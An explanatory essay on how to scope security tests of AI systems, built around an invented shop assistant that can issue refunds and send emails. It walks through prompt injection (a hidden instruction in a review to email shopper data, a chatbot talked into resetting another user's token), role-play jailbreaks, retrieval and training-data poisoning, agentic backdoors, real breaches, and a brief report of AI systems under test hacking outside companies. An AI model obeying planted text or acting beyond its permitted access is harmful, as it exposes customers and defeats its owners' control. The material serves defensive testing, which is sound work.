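# Scoping security assessments of AI systems: common errors and their consequences

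## What a scope decides and what an AI system contains

A security assessment is a planned effort to find out how someone could attack a system and with what effect. The term includes penetration tests, in which testers try to break in as an attacker would, and red teaming, a broader search for flaws that, for AI systems, also covers harmful answers and misuse. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a classic US government guide, describes testing as running a system under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with its expected behaviour. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand which system to test, under what conditions, and what counts as misbehaviour.

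The scope is the written decision on which components, attackers, methods, repetitions and dates an assessment covers, and what it leaves out. Testers with too narrow a scope miss weaknesses that an attacker would find, while a scope that is too wide or too vague makes the client pay for unnecessary work. In practice, the scope often follows the client's internal divisions, which attackers have no reason to respect. Zeltser observes in *Technical and Political Boundaries of Security Assessments* that many clients buy a test of either web applications or network services because different teams look after the two and pay from different budgets.

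### The sample assistant

The sample assistant is an invented customer support assistant on a shop's website. It runs on a hosted model, which is a language model that another company operates and the shop's software reaches over the internet. An attacker can get text to the model through chat messages, past support tickets, product reviews and incoming emails. The assistant has three tools, which let it look up an order, issue a refund of up to $200 and send an email.

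Before launch, the shop's manager asks whether the assistant is safe. That question is too broad to test, so whoever writes the scope has to break it into smaller ones, such as whether a customer can get a refund on someone else's order, or whether a stranger who has only posted a product review can make the assistant email a shopper's details to an outside address. For the review attack, the scope might specify that one tester posts reviews from a new account while another asks the assistant about the product, and that the attack succeeds if an email goes to an address the shopper never gave. It would also set the version of the assistant and the number of attempts, say 20 for each wording of the review. It would require testers to use dummy customers and to stop if a message reached a real person.

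Four inputs and three tools make twelve pairs, from "a chat message triggers a refund" to "a review triggers an email". A tester who only types into the chat window can cover at most three, and none if the tools are switched off in the test set-up. The count is rough, because some pairs are more dangerous than others and an attacker can chain tools (look up an order, then email the result), but it gives a quick idea of how much a scope leaves out.

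### The parts of an AI system

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, distinguish the AI model, which learns from data to make predictions or decisions, from the AI system, which joins one or more models to data inputs, hardware, software and interfaces. Devansh, in *AI pentest scoping playbook*, a practitioner's guide, splits the system into five layers:

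- The model. The shop rents its model and cannot inspect the inside. If it fine-tuned the model (trained it further on the shop's own data), it would control part of the training and could test that part.
- The data pipeline, which is everything that carries data to the model, from training sets to documents fetched while it answers. The sample assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): software fetches tickets and reviews related to a question and gives them to the model along with the question.
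- The application, including the chat window, the login, the logs and the system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the shop places before every conversation.
- Agents and tools. A tool is a function that the model can call, such as a database query or a refund. An agent is a model that chooses and carries out actions in several steps by calling tools. The sample assistant is one: it can look up an order, read the result and then decide to issue a refund.
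- The infrastructure underneath, with its servers, access keys, software libraries and administrator accounts.

Damage in one layer of an AI system can start in another. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, which draws lessons from two exposures of AI systems in early 2026, argues that repairing the application alone is not enough. It advises organisations to put version control and integrity checks on prompts and retrieval data, and to require authentication on every API.

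Include Security's *LLMs in Applications* reduces the scoping of tools to one main question, which is what the model can access. In its example, a support chatbot can reset a customer's token, a secret key to another service. The system prompt allows customers to reset only their own tokens. A user called Eve asks the chatbot to reset Bob's token, and it refuses. She then writes that Bob has requested the reset, and the chatbot resets the token and shows her the new one. The dialogue is an illustration rather than a measured result, but Include Security draws a sound rule from it for planning a test, which is that testers should assume a user can obtain whatever the model can read and trigger whatever the model can do. The remedy is to check permissions in ordinary code outside the model. Eve's request would then carry her own credentials, which the model cannot alter.

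### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and poisoning

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace many of the weaknesses of language model applications to the model receiving data and instructions through the same channel, so that text meant as data can work as a command. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a customer might tell a shop's chat assistant that the refund rules no longer apply and that it must pay. In an indirect injection, the attacker's text is in data the model reads. For example, a stranger might write a shoe review with a hidden instruction to email a shopper's order history to an outside address. The victim is then a shopper who only asked about shoes. Vassilev and colleagues point out that indirect injection often harms the user in this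 way.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. In role play, a common method, a user asks the sample assistant to speak as a character who has no rules, and in that role it explains how to forge a receipt. This attack uses no tools, so the shop can learn very little about its refunds from a low count of jailbreaks.

Poisoning means planting harmful content in data that a model learns from or retrieves. Suppose someone writes in a support ticket, in the style of an employee, that the shop refunds shoes after two years of wear. Months later, the assistant retrieves the ticket and repeats the false rule to another customer. A filter that looks for injected instructions would miss the ticket because it contains no command. Vassilev and colleagues limit the term to training in their glossary, but their main text also describes "knowledge base poisoning"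 in RAG systems. The wider sense matters more for the sample assistant because the shop hasn't trained anything itself.

### The five decisions

A scope has to specify which components are tested, what attacker is assumed, how many times tests are repeated, how long the result holds, and what limits apply to the testers.

For the components, Scarfone and colleagues want a list of the systems that testers may examine, identified by network address, and a second list of those they may not, such as a payroll database that the organisation considers too important to risk. If part of the system is on another company's network, that company usually has to agree to the testing in writing. This applies to the shop, because its model runs on its hosting company's machines.

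The attacker needs a description too: what this person can write to, what they know and how long they keep trying. Vassilev and colleagues list four capabilities of attackers on generative AI:

| Capability | What it means for the sample assistant |
|---|---|
| Query access | Typing into the chat |
| Resource control | Writing a review, ticket or email that the model later reads |
| Training data control | Planting examples in old tickets, if the shop used them for fine-tuning |
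| Model control | Changing the model itself, for example through a stolen fine-tuning account |

An attacker's knowledge can range from a full view of the model's internals (a "white-box" attack) to almost nothing (a "black-box" attack). Effort is harder to specify. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck can find. A scope can address effort by stating, for example, whether testers may use adaptive attacks, which they change in response to the system's behavior, or only a fixed list of prompts.

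Repetitions matter because a model can answer the same message differently. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its goal, but this figure is hard to interpret without the number of attempts per test case. If testers tried 100 cases once each and attacks succeeded in 10, the rate is 10 percent. If they tried each case 50 times and counted a case as broken if any attempt succeeded, 10 broken cases could mean as few as 10 successes in 5,000 attempts, or 0.2 percent.

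Assessment results can also go out of date. Vassilev and colleagues note that an evaluation measures weaknesses at "a particular moment in time", and that new attacks or more capable models may change the outcome. Ahmad and colleagues point out that findings on an early copy of a model can be obsolete once the developer updates the system, and that a copy without its safety measures does not represent the product customers will use. For the sample assistant, the scope should therefore record the model version, the tools and the state of the ticket archive, and list the changes that call for a new test.

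The rules of engagement are the part of the agreement that sets what testers may touch, what they may not, and when they must stop. The template by Scarfone and colleagues has space for the criteria for halting a test and the procedure for resuming it. Such limits matter even more when the system being tested can itself act. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure that AI systems it was testing had hacked into three outside companies. TechRepublic's *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error* criticizes a test whose designers defined the scope by the target's name, not by what the model had permission to reach.

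### Why scopes for web applications fit badly

Many security teams already have a template for web application tests. As Devansh describes it, the client lists the addresses where the application accepts requests, defines who may log in, excludes the production databases, and lets testers look for known weaknesses. These include SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts a command into a database query, and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run their code in someone else's browser.

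The template fails on the sample assistant in places where it seems to work. The product review form would be on the list. A web tester enters a script, sees that the page displays it as harmless text, and marks the form as safe, which it is for browsers. But a plain English sentence addressed to the assistant would pass the same check and do damage later, when the model reads the review. Permissions raise a similar problem. A tester can log in as Eve and correctly confirm that her account has no right to reset Bob's token. But if the chatbot has that right and Eve can talk to it, she may still be able to get the token reset.

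Devansh gives a list of common mistakes, which reads as a blunt statement of the whole problem:

- testing the application around the model and not the model;
- ignoring fine-tuning and other parts of the model's life that the organisation controls;
- leaving out the document store;
- trying single prompts where an attacker would spread the attack over ten turns of conversation;
- trusting a hosted model and so skipping the code that connects to it;
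- looking for technical flaws and ignoring harmful content;
- overlooking what agents can do with their tools;
- testing once before launch and never again.

Devansh makes clear that these are personal views, and the tone is polemical. Devansh gives no measurement to support the claim that repackaged tests miss 80 percent of what an attacker could target. The list of mistakes is also lopsided, since most entries concern components and none covers the number of repetitions or the limits on testers, although Devansh discusses variable outputs and rules of engagement elsewhere in the guide.

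Practitioners also disagree about how much to include. Devansh wants the client to map every attack route in a scope document of 10 to 20 pages. Include Security would base the hours on what the system can access, so a chatbot that only quotes public documents needs little time and one that can change accounts needs much more. Include Security's rule seems more useful for anyone with a fixed budget, provided the client knows what the model can access. Devansh's long questionnaire about data, tools and permissions is a good way to find out. The web test is still necessary with either approach, because an AI system's login page and servers can fail like any others.

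### Evidence on what a scoping error costs

Evidence on the consequences of these errors comes from experiments, from incidents in which an attacker used a kind of component that narrow tests skip, and from incidents in which the organisation says its tests did not cover the component the attacker used.

In an experiment, researchers attack a system by a route that a narrow test would miss and measure how often they succeed. Vassilev and colleagues cite AgentDojo, a framework for testing whether text returned by an agent's tools can hijack the agent, and PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants documents in a knowledge base so that the model gives a chosen answer to a chosen question. A tester who used only the chat window would not encounter either kind of attack. Experiments can isolate one omission and measure its effect. How well the result applies to a particular shop depends on how closely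 its assistant resembles the researchers' set-up.

In 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined McHire, a recruitment site for McDonald's restaurants on which Olivia, a chatbot made by Paradox.ai, interviews applicants. According to HotHardware's *Super-Size Security Fail*, their first attempt, prompt injection against the chatbot, failed. They then tried a login link meant for Paradox.ai staff and got in with the username and password "123456". A flaw in an internal programming interface let them read other people's chats by changing a number in a request. According to the researchers' own account, ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, they could have retrieved the data of more than 64 million applicants. They opened only a handful of records. An assessment limited to Olivia's conversation might well have found no problems, although nobody can rerun the incident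 with a different scope to check.

An admission by the organisation would link the scope to the damage most directly, but such admissions are rare. Companies seldom publish their scope documents, and Ahmad and colleagues treat disclosing a test's scope and assumptions as optional for developers. Computing's *McDonald’s AI hiring bot exposed 64 million applicants’ details* quotes a statement from Paradox.ai that comes close to such an admission: "none of our penetration tests previously identified the issue". Krebs on Security (2025) adds that the company's annual penetration tests had not found the test account, which was last used in 2019, and that in February 2019 the company had announced passing audits against two fairly comprehensive security standards. The statement doesn't make clear whether the testers overlooked a staff login that was in their scope or never had permission to try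 it, so we can't tell whether the company needed better testing within its existing scope or a wider scope.

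## Testing the model or the application instead of the whole system

Testing only Olivia's conversation would have been a model-only test, in which testers send messages to a language model and judge its replies. The opposite error is a web-only test, in which testers examine the login, forms and servers but treat the model as a component that returns text. Either test can be done competently, but a company can buy both and still have nobody checking the connections between the model and the ordinary software.

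A model-only test is easy to set up because testers need only access to the model and a list of prompts. The available tools also encourage it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) observes that most open-source tools for attacking AI are research code that leaves out much of the software around the model. Testers who assess only the web application have a practical reason to replace the real model with a stand-in that answers every message with "Thank you, we'll be in touch", because the stand-in costs nothing to run and behaves the same way each time.

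### One request through the sample assistant

Suppose the shop orders a model-only test from one firm and a web-only test from another. A customer then asks the sample assistant to repeat, exactly as typed, a delivery note that contains a line of script a browser would run. The request passes through six steps.

| Step | Model-only testers | Web-only testers |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's server receives the message and checks the login | Skip this step by sending prompts straight to the model | Check it thoroughly |
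| Software fetches related tickets and reviews | Skip it, or paste in a few examples | Check who can open the archive, but not how its text affects the model |
| The application adds the system prompt and sends everything to the hosting company | Use a copy of the system prompt, if the shop supplied one | Look for a leaked access key |
| The model writes a reply or asks for a tool | Check it thoroughly | Get the stand-in's fixed reply |
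| The application runs the tool, if the model asked for one | Read the model's request but never run it | Check the ordinary order page, which uses different code |
| The customer's page and the staff console display the reply | Read the reply in a results file | Check how the page displays the customer's own words |

The flaw is in how the chat page and the staff console display messages. The shop's developers made both show customers' messages as plain text, which is safe. But they wanted the assistant's replies to have bold type and links, so they let the browser treat those replies as page code. The assistant repeats the script as asked. When a support employee later opens the conversation to look into a complaint, the employee's browser runs the script with the employee's login. An employee can approve refunds far above the assistant's $200 limit.

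Both firms would have passed this system, and both reports would be accurate. Copying out a customer's note is not a fault in the model. The web testers typed a script into the chat box and saw it appear as harmless text, but the stand-in for the model never repeated it. To find the flaw, one tester has to send the message through the real chat window to the real model and then open the staff console. The shop should fix this with ordinary web security, by treating the model's replies as untrusted text, as it already does with the customer's messages.

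A request can also do damage without looking like an attack. Willison (2026) describes a video in which a hacker politely asks Meta's AI support bot to link someone else's Instagram account to a new email address. Meta had connected the bot to its account recovery process, and the bot could skip the usual steps. Willison thinks the request hardly counts as prompt injection. Someone testing only the model with a list of jailbreaks would have little reason to include it. If they did, there would be no real account behind the bot, so a reply saying that the new address had been linked would look like a harmless fabrication.

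### The argument for testing whole systems

Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that AI red teaming should become a specialised branch of the older practice of red teaming computer networks, mainly because a red team's job is to imitate an attacker. Attackers take the easiest way in, whether through a model or a password form, so a team allowed to attack only one of these isn't imitating a real attacker.

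They also point out that components that are each secure can be vulnerable in combination, as the shop's chat page and its model are. Engineers can also build a secure system from insecure components if they put the right controls around them. Testing one component can therefore make the whole system seem more or less secure than it is.

As evidence, Sinha and colleagues use a review of 99 published papers on AI red teaming and 69 on conventional red teaming. None of the conventional papers described an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported agreeing terms with a client beforehand, scanning for weaknesses or breaking into ordinary software. This split is weaker evidence about commercial testing than it first appears, because researchers publish what is new and may leave out routine scanning even when they did it, and because sorting papers into AI and conventional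 groups partly guarantees the result. Sinha and colleagues also report no trial in which a combined team found more flaws than two separate teams.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers disagree. These researchers consider AI different enough from other software to need its own centres for reporting flaws and its own reward schemes for people who find them, and they worry that the habits of network security would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems differ in kind, their vulnerabilities do not, because attackers take the easiest route available. That reply seems too quick. Attackers' preferences are a good guide to what a test should include, but not to how a flaw behaves once someone has found it. Sinha and colleagues later say that failures of AI models are often hard to explain and that many of the best-known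 weaknesses have no fix. Their better answer is that conventional security has also lived with unfixable flaws, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in computer processors, by patching particular attacks and adding other layers of protection.

This disagreement matters little when writing a scope. Two specialist teams can test the sample assistant well if one named person is responsible for following requests from the chat window to the staff console, and a merged team can still miss the script if its members divide the work by component.

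Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, also criticize testing only the model, but they define the system much more broadly. They want "micro-level" red teaming of the model alongside "macro-level" red teaming of the whole project, which covers seven stages: the first idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the first stage, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, which for the shop could mean asking whether a refund form would satisfy customers just as well.

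The two papers disagree about what red teaming is for. Sinha and colleagues define it as imitating adversaries, while Majumdar and colleagues object to treating it as strictly adversarial and think companies miss its purpose when they test only what they have already built. The questions they want asked early are worth asking, since the answers may remove a risk that no later test could, but they suit a planning meeting better than a two-week testing contract. Majumdar and colleagues also want red teams to consider hardware, software, networks, data and people, but a client who put all of that into one scope could not tell when the testers had finished. Testers with a fixed number of days need a running system and a particular attacker to imitate.

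### What a model-only test can support

Testing only the model is faster and less risky than testing the whole assistant. If the shop is choosing between two hosted models, it can send the same 300 prompts to each model ten times, collect 6,000 replies overnight and score them all by the same rules. When the hosting company releases a new version, the shop can repeat the test and compare the results. If the shop tested the whole assistant this way, every attempt might send an email or issue a refund, and someone would have to restore the dummy orders afterwards.

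Some harms also lie entirely in the reply. If the assistant insults a customer, the harm is done once the customer reads the message, and a model-only test with the shop's own system prompt can give a fair idea of how often this happens. Even here, the testers should ask what an attacker gains. Sinha and colleagues cite critics who fault jailbreak research for pursuing small increases in the attack success rate without considering whether a web search would find the same content. An attacker who wants the shop's money needs the shop's assistant, but probably doesn't need it to find instructions for forging a receipt.

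For attacks that end in an action, a model-only test measures one factor out of several. Take the hostile review that tells the assistant to email a shopper's details to an outside address. Three things have to happen:

- the software retrieves the review, in a share *r* of shoppers' questions about the product;
- the model follows the instruction, in a share *f* of the cases where it receives the review;
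- the shop's software actually sends the email, in a share *s* of the cases where the model asks for it.

The share of questions that end in a leak is *r* × *f* × *s*, and a model-only test estimates only *f*. Suppose the software retrieves the review for 30 percent of questions. Model A follows the instruction 2 percent of the time and model B 20 percent, so A looks ten times better on the model-only test. If the shop uses A and lets the email tool send to any address, the leak rate is 0.30 × 0.02 × 1, or 0.6 percent. If it uses B but the email tool accepts only the address on the shopper's account, *s* is zero and this attack never succeeds.

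Multiplying the shares works only if testers measure each one under the conditions that the previous step creates. A model may follow an instruction more or less often when it arrives among five genuine reviews than when a tester pastes it in alone. Careful testers who tested only the model would therefore report that model A followed fewer of these instructions than model B, with this system prompt and these settings. The manager couldn't learn from that report whether the assistant leaks customers' details.

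### Ordinary flaws in two AI products

In the McHire case, Carroll and Curry thought that Olivia was probably limited to a list of prepared replies, which would explain why their prompt injection failed. Their whole review took a few hours, and they got around the chatbot in several steps, each of which depended on the one before. As ian.sh recounts, the password they guessed made them administrators of a test restaurant whose only employees worked for Paradox.ai, so at first they couldn't see anyone's real data. They found the flaw in the programming interface only after they applied for one of the restaurant's dummy jobs and watched how the site loaded their application. The flaw exposed details that included a token that would have let them log in as the applicant.

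A tester with no staff account would have had to guess the password before reaching the second flaw. That is a good reason for a client to give testers an account at every level of access, including those normally reserved for employees or suppliers. Testers can then look for flaws behind a login even if they fail to break through it.

Paradox.ai's own account, *Responsible Security Update* (2025), adds that the company tightened its password rules after creating the test account but never changed that account's password. It says the researchers downloaded seven chat records, five of which contained personal details. It also admits that earlier penetration tests missed "the issue". This admission comes directly after a sentence about the flaw in the programming interface, so it may refer to that flaw and not to the password, but Krebs on Security reads it as covering the test account. When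 Krebs asked about the 2019 audits, Paradox.ai answered that its contractors didn't have to meet its internal security standards at the time, which may explain why the weak password remained.

According to Communications of the ACM, McDonald's, the customer, said that it holds suppliers to high standards of data protection and that it had required Paradox.ai to fix the problem immediately. Putting a standard in a contract doesn't test whether the supplier meets it, and the reported statement doesn't mention whether McDonald's had ever tested McHire itself.

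The second product is Lilli, an assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its own employees. In February 2026 CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, tested it with an AI agent. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent found public documentation for more than 200 addresses where Lilli's software accepted requests, 22 of which required no login. One of these stored users' searches in a database. Requests to it contained pairs of field names and values. Lilli's software handled the values safely but pasted the field names directly into the database command, so an attacker could hide a command in a field name. The agent sent fifteen trial requests, learning from each error message, and then began to receive live data.

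This was SQL injection, which web testers were looking for long before chatbots existed. It was more serious in an AI product because, according to CodeWall, the database also held Lilli's system prompts and the agent could write to it. An attacker could have changed the assistant's instructions for every consultant at the firm with a single request (CodeWall doesn't claim to have done so). At the shop, the equivalent would be changing one line of the system prompt to tell the assistant to approve every refund under $200. The model would treat that line as the shop's own instruction, so the attacker wouldn't need to trick it in conversation.

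A tester who examines only the web application could find such a flaw and still underrate it by reporting that outsiders can read the database but omitting what happens when they write to it. CodeWall overstates the problem when it says that a changed prompt leaves no log trail. There will be a trail if the owner logs changes to the database, which a tester can check.

The two companies' accounts of the damage differ. CodeWall says the data it could reach included 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files. McKinsey (2026) says it fixed the flaw within hours and that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else had accessed client data. Both accounts could be true, because an agent can count records and read a few employee identifiers without opening a client's documents. An independent commentary, *CodeWall says it hacked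 McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), concludes that the vulnerability is credible but the evidence does not fully support the claimed impact, which seems about right.

The only claims about earlier tests come from CodeWall, which has a commercial interest in showing that other people's tests fail. CodeWall wrote in its post that McKinsey's internal scanners had found nothing in more than two years of use. Its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that penetration tests by outside firms had also missed the flaw. He said McKinsey's staff had proofread and amended the post before publication, which gives the post some extra weight, but the post doesn't include the claim about outside firms. McKinsey's statement doesn't mention earlier tests.

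If Price is right, the testers would have had the vulnerable component of Lilli in scope but used methods that couldn't detect the flaw. A wider scope would then not have helped McKinsey, although a more patient search of the same addresses might have. CodeWall reports that ZAP, a widely used free web application scanner, also missed the flaw.

### What a supplier's tests leave to the customer

A shop that rents its model may assume that the hosting company has already tested it. That may be true of the model, but the hosting company has never seen the shop's staff console. It doesn't know which reviews the software retrieves or what a refund request does once it reaches the shop's server. The contract settles the details, but the division of work for a hosted model usually looks something like this:

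| Part | The hosting company secures | The shop still has to secure |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its training, its stored files and the servers it runs on | The choice of version, and its behaviour with the shop's own system prompt |
| Access key | Issuing the key and cancelling it on request | Storing the key, limiting who can use it and replacing it after a leak |
| Text | What it receives and keeps | What the shop sends, including old tickets and reviews |
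| Tools | The format in which the model asks for an action | Whether to carry out the action, and for whom |
| Software | The packages on its own servers | Every package that the shop installs |

The last row is easy to overlook because developers often install packages written by strangers. An attacker who takes over the account of a popular package's maintainer can publish a version that copies access keys from every machine that installs it. A shop that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers also becomes responsible for most of the hosting company's column. It should check that the model file is the one the developer published and that loading it won't run hidden code, which some file formats allow.

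A supplier can also expose its customers even when neither its model nor their websites have a fault. Salesloft's Drift powers an AI chatbot used on many corporate websites (Krebs on Security, 2025). Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where companies keep customer records and support cases. The connection used OAuth tokens, which are strings of characters that let one service access another without a password.

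According to Salesloft, as reported by SecurityWeek, the attack began in the company's GitHub account, not in a chatbot. Between March and June 2025 an attacker got into that account, where Salesloft stored program code, and downloaded some of the code. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud servers and took the customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

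Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker then used the tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. One query could return up to 10,000 support cases at a time. The attacker then searched the stolen text for passwords and keys to other services. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August, but a week later the investigators found that the attacker had also used tokens from Drift's email connection. They then advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to the product as potentially compromised.

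Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was one of hundreds of victims. The attacker took the text of its support cases, which included 104 of Cloudflare's own access tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise*. Cloudflare replaced all the tokens and saw no suspicious use of them. It accepted some responsibility for the breach, writing, "We are responsible for the choice of tools we use".

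Testing only the Drift chatbot's model could not have revealed any of this, and neither could testing only a customer's website, where the chat window was working normally. These accounts don't show that the customers wrote bad scopes. They don't describe what the customers or Salesloft had tested, and a customer would have needed Salesloft's permission to attack its GitHub account or servers.

A customer needs only its own permission to test how much damage a stolen token would do. If the shop connected the sample assistant to an outside ticket service, the scope could include a test that assumes the token has leaked. Testers would receive a copy of it in a test account filled with dummy tickets, try to export 10,000 of them, and record which fields they could read, whether those included any dummy passwords, and how long it took anyone to notice. If the assistant only needs a shopper's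 most recent ticket, the shop should limit the token to that. It should also practise cancelling the token without waiting for the supplier to explain what has gone wrong. Krebs on Security points out that when Salesloft first alerted customers, on 20 August, it asked them to renew their connections but didn't say that anyone had stolen the tokens.

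## Leaving out the data the system learns from and reads

The attacker who stole the Drift tokens took text out of companies' ticket systems. An attacker can also add text and wait for a model to learn from it or read it. For the sample assistant, that text could be in the data the hosting company trained the model on, the examples the shop uses if it fine-tunes the model, the tickets and reviews the software fetches, or any notes the assistant keeps between conversations. Different people can write to each of these, and a tester who only types into the chat window may not test any of them.

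### Training data

A language model first learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from public web pages, so anyone who can publish or edit a page can try to get text into that collection. In a backdoor attack, the planted pages train the model to behave differently when its input contains a particular string of characters, called the trigger. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so a tester at the chat window would have to guess it. If the trigger is three words from a list of 10,000, there are a trillion possible phrases. A tester who tries one phrase in each of 6,000 messages has about one chance in 170 million of finding it.

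Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document contained an ordinary passage, the trigger and then several hundred random word fragments, meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger.

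The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of its training data. If the attacker had needed to control 0.1 percent of that data, as some earlier work assumed, the attack would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

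The planted behaviour was almost harmless, since a customer who got gibberish would complain and the shop would lose one conversation. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they left open whether more complicated behaviour would need more documents. In a smaller experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

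In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the 2025 study, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harmful backdoor. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. Its trigger was any file path containing "anthropic", which could appear on the target's machine without the attacker's help. When 0.1 percent of the training text was poisoned (roughly 500,000 documents), the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 percent of the test requests. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents issued it in at most 0.06 percent of attempts, and they matched clean agents on tests of ability, so a normal evaluation would have found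 nothing wrong.

It would therefore be a mistake to assume that 250 documents are enough to plant any backdoor. When Hu and colleagues cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, the command appeared for only 1.4 percent of requests. But that result came from a single training run with a different trigger, a string of rare characters, which reached only 20 percent even with the full number of documents. They didn't test the file path with 2,500 documents, and they never tested 250. The attack succeeded more often in larger models, rising from 13.1 percent in the smallest of the three to 92.7 percent in the largest. All three were far smaller than leading commercial models, so how well it would work on those is a guess.

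### Fine-tuning data

If the shop fine-tuned its model on old tickets, each example would pair a customer's message with a reply from an employee or contractor. The model would learn mainly to imitate the replies. To teach it something wrong, a customer would therefore have to get an employee to write it, while a dishonest contractor could write it directly. Souly and colleagues mention contractors as a possible way to poison training data, but say researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning web pages.

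They also fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The shop therefore can't count on thousands of genuine tickets to dilute a few bad ones, and a spot check may miss them as well. If 50 of 20,000 tickets are planted and an employee reads 200 at random, the chance of seeing none of the planted ones is about 60 percent.

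For a better test, testers could plant 50 harmless examples in which a made-up product code always gets the same odd reply, then see whether the shop's screening removes them before training. If it doesn't, the shop can fine-tune a disposable copy of the model on the data and check whether the code triggers the reply. Colleagues who test that copy through the chat window without knowing the code will probably report that it behaves normally.

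More fine-tuning may weaken a backdoor, but the shop shouldn't rely on that. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), one simple backdoor kept up to 91 percent of its effect after later fine-tuning in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but only 4 percent in one with 1.5 billion. Hu and colleagues found the opposite effect of model size for poisoned web text. The same 2025 experiments suggest that attackers can make a backdoor last in larger models by designing the trigger more carefully.

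### How retrieval selects a document

Customers, reviewers and people who send emails can write text that the sample assistant later fetches. The shop's software cuts each ticket and review into short chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a customer asks a question, the software turns it into a vector too, scores every chunk against the question's vector and fetches the few with the highest scores for the model to read.

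A common score is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose the question "Can I return worn shoes?" becomes (0.9, 0.4).

- A genuine ticket about returns, at (0.8, 0.5), scores 0.72 + 0.20 = 0.92.
- A ticket about a late parcel, at (0.1, 0.9), scores 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45.
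- A planted ticket with a false returns rule, at (0.9, 0.5), scores 0.81 + 0.20 = 1.01.

If the software fetches two chunks, the model receives both the planted ticket and the genuine one, which contain competing rules. Being fetched meets one condition for a successful attack, but the planted ticket must also change the model's answer.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, built their attack around these two conditions. They used 100 factual questions and a database of 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia, from which the software fetched five for each question. They chose a false answer to each question, had a language model write five short passages supporting it, and put the question itself at the start of each passage so that it would score highly. The attacker in this test could not read the database or send queries to the system. The researchers also tried the two halves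 of the planted text separately:

| Planted text, five copies or versions per question | Share of the fetched passages that were planted | Share of questions with the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question followed by the false passage | 96% | 97% |

The software always fetched copies of the question, but these contained no false information for the model to repeat. The false passages worked when the software fetched them, but it often didn't. Only combining the question with a false passage met both conditions nearly every time.

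A tester at the chat window usually sees no malicious data, because before launch the ticket archive probably contains only clean dummy tickets. In *Attack surfaces and the checkpoint flow*, Bahmad (2026) describes a hypothetical support bot whose developers test the chat input thoroughly and scan the replies for secrets. An attacker then adds a document to the bot's knowledge base, and the bot retrieves it when a customer asks an ordinary question. Bahmad, a penetration testing manager, calls this a scoping gap because the test plan omitted the content the bot retrieves.

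### How far the poisoning results apply

The 97 percent in PoisonedRAG comes from a set-up that favours the attacker. The software fetched five passages and the attacker had planted five, so the model usually read only the planted passages. When Zou and colleagues increased the number of passages fetched beyond five, the attack worked less often. They also used models from 2023, and the system answered only 70 percent of the Wikipedia questions correctly even without an attack.

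In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) argues that a test like this measures whether a model follows what it reads, not how it handles conflicting evidence. Korn planted one document per question, let the standard system fetch ten documents, and used a newer model, GPT-5-mini. The planted text dismissed the correct answer as outdated, a method taken from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). At the shop, an attacker might write that many old tickets still give the 30-day limit but that the latest policy allows two years.

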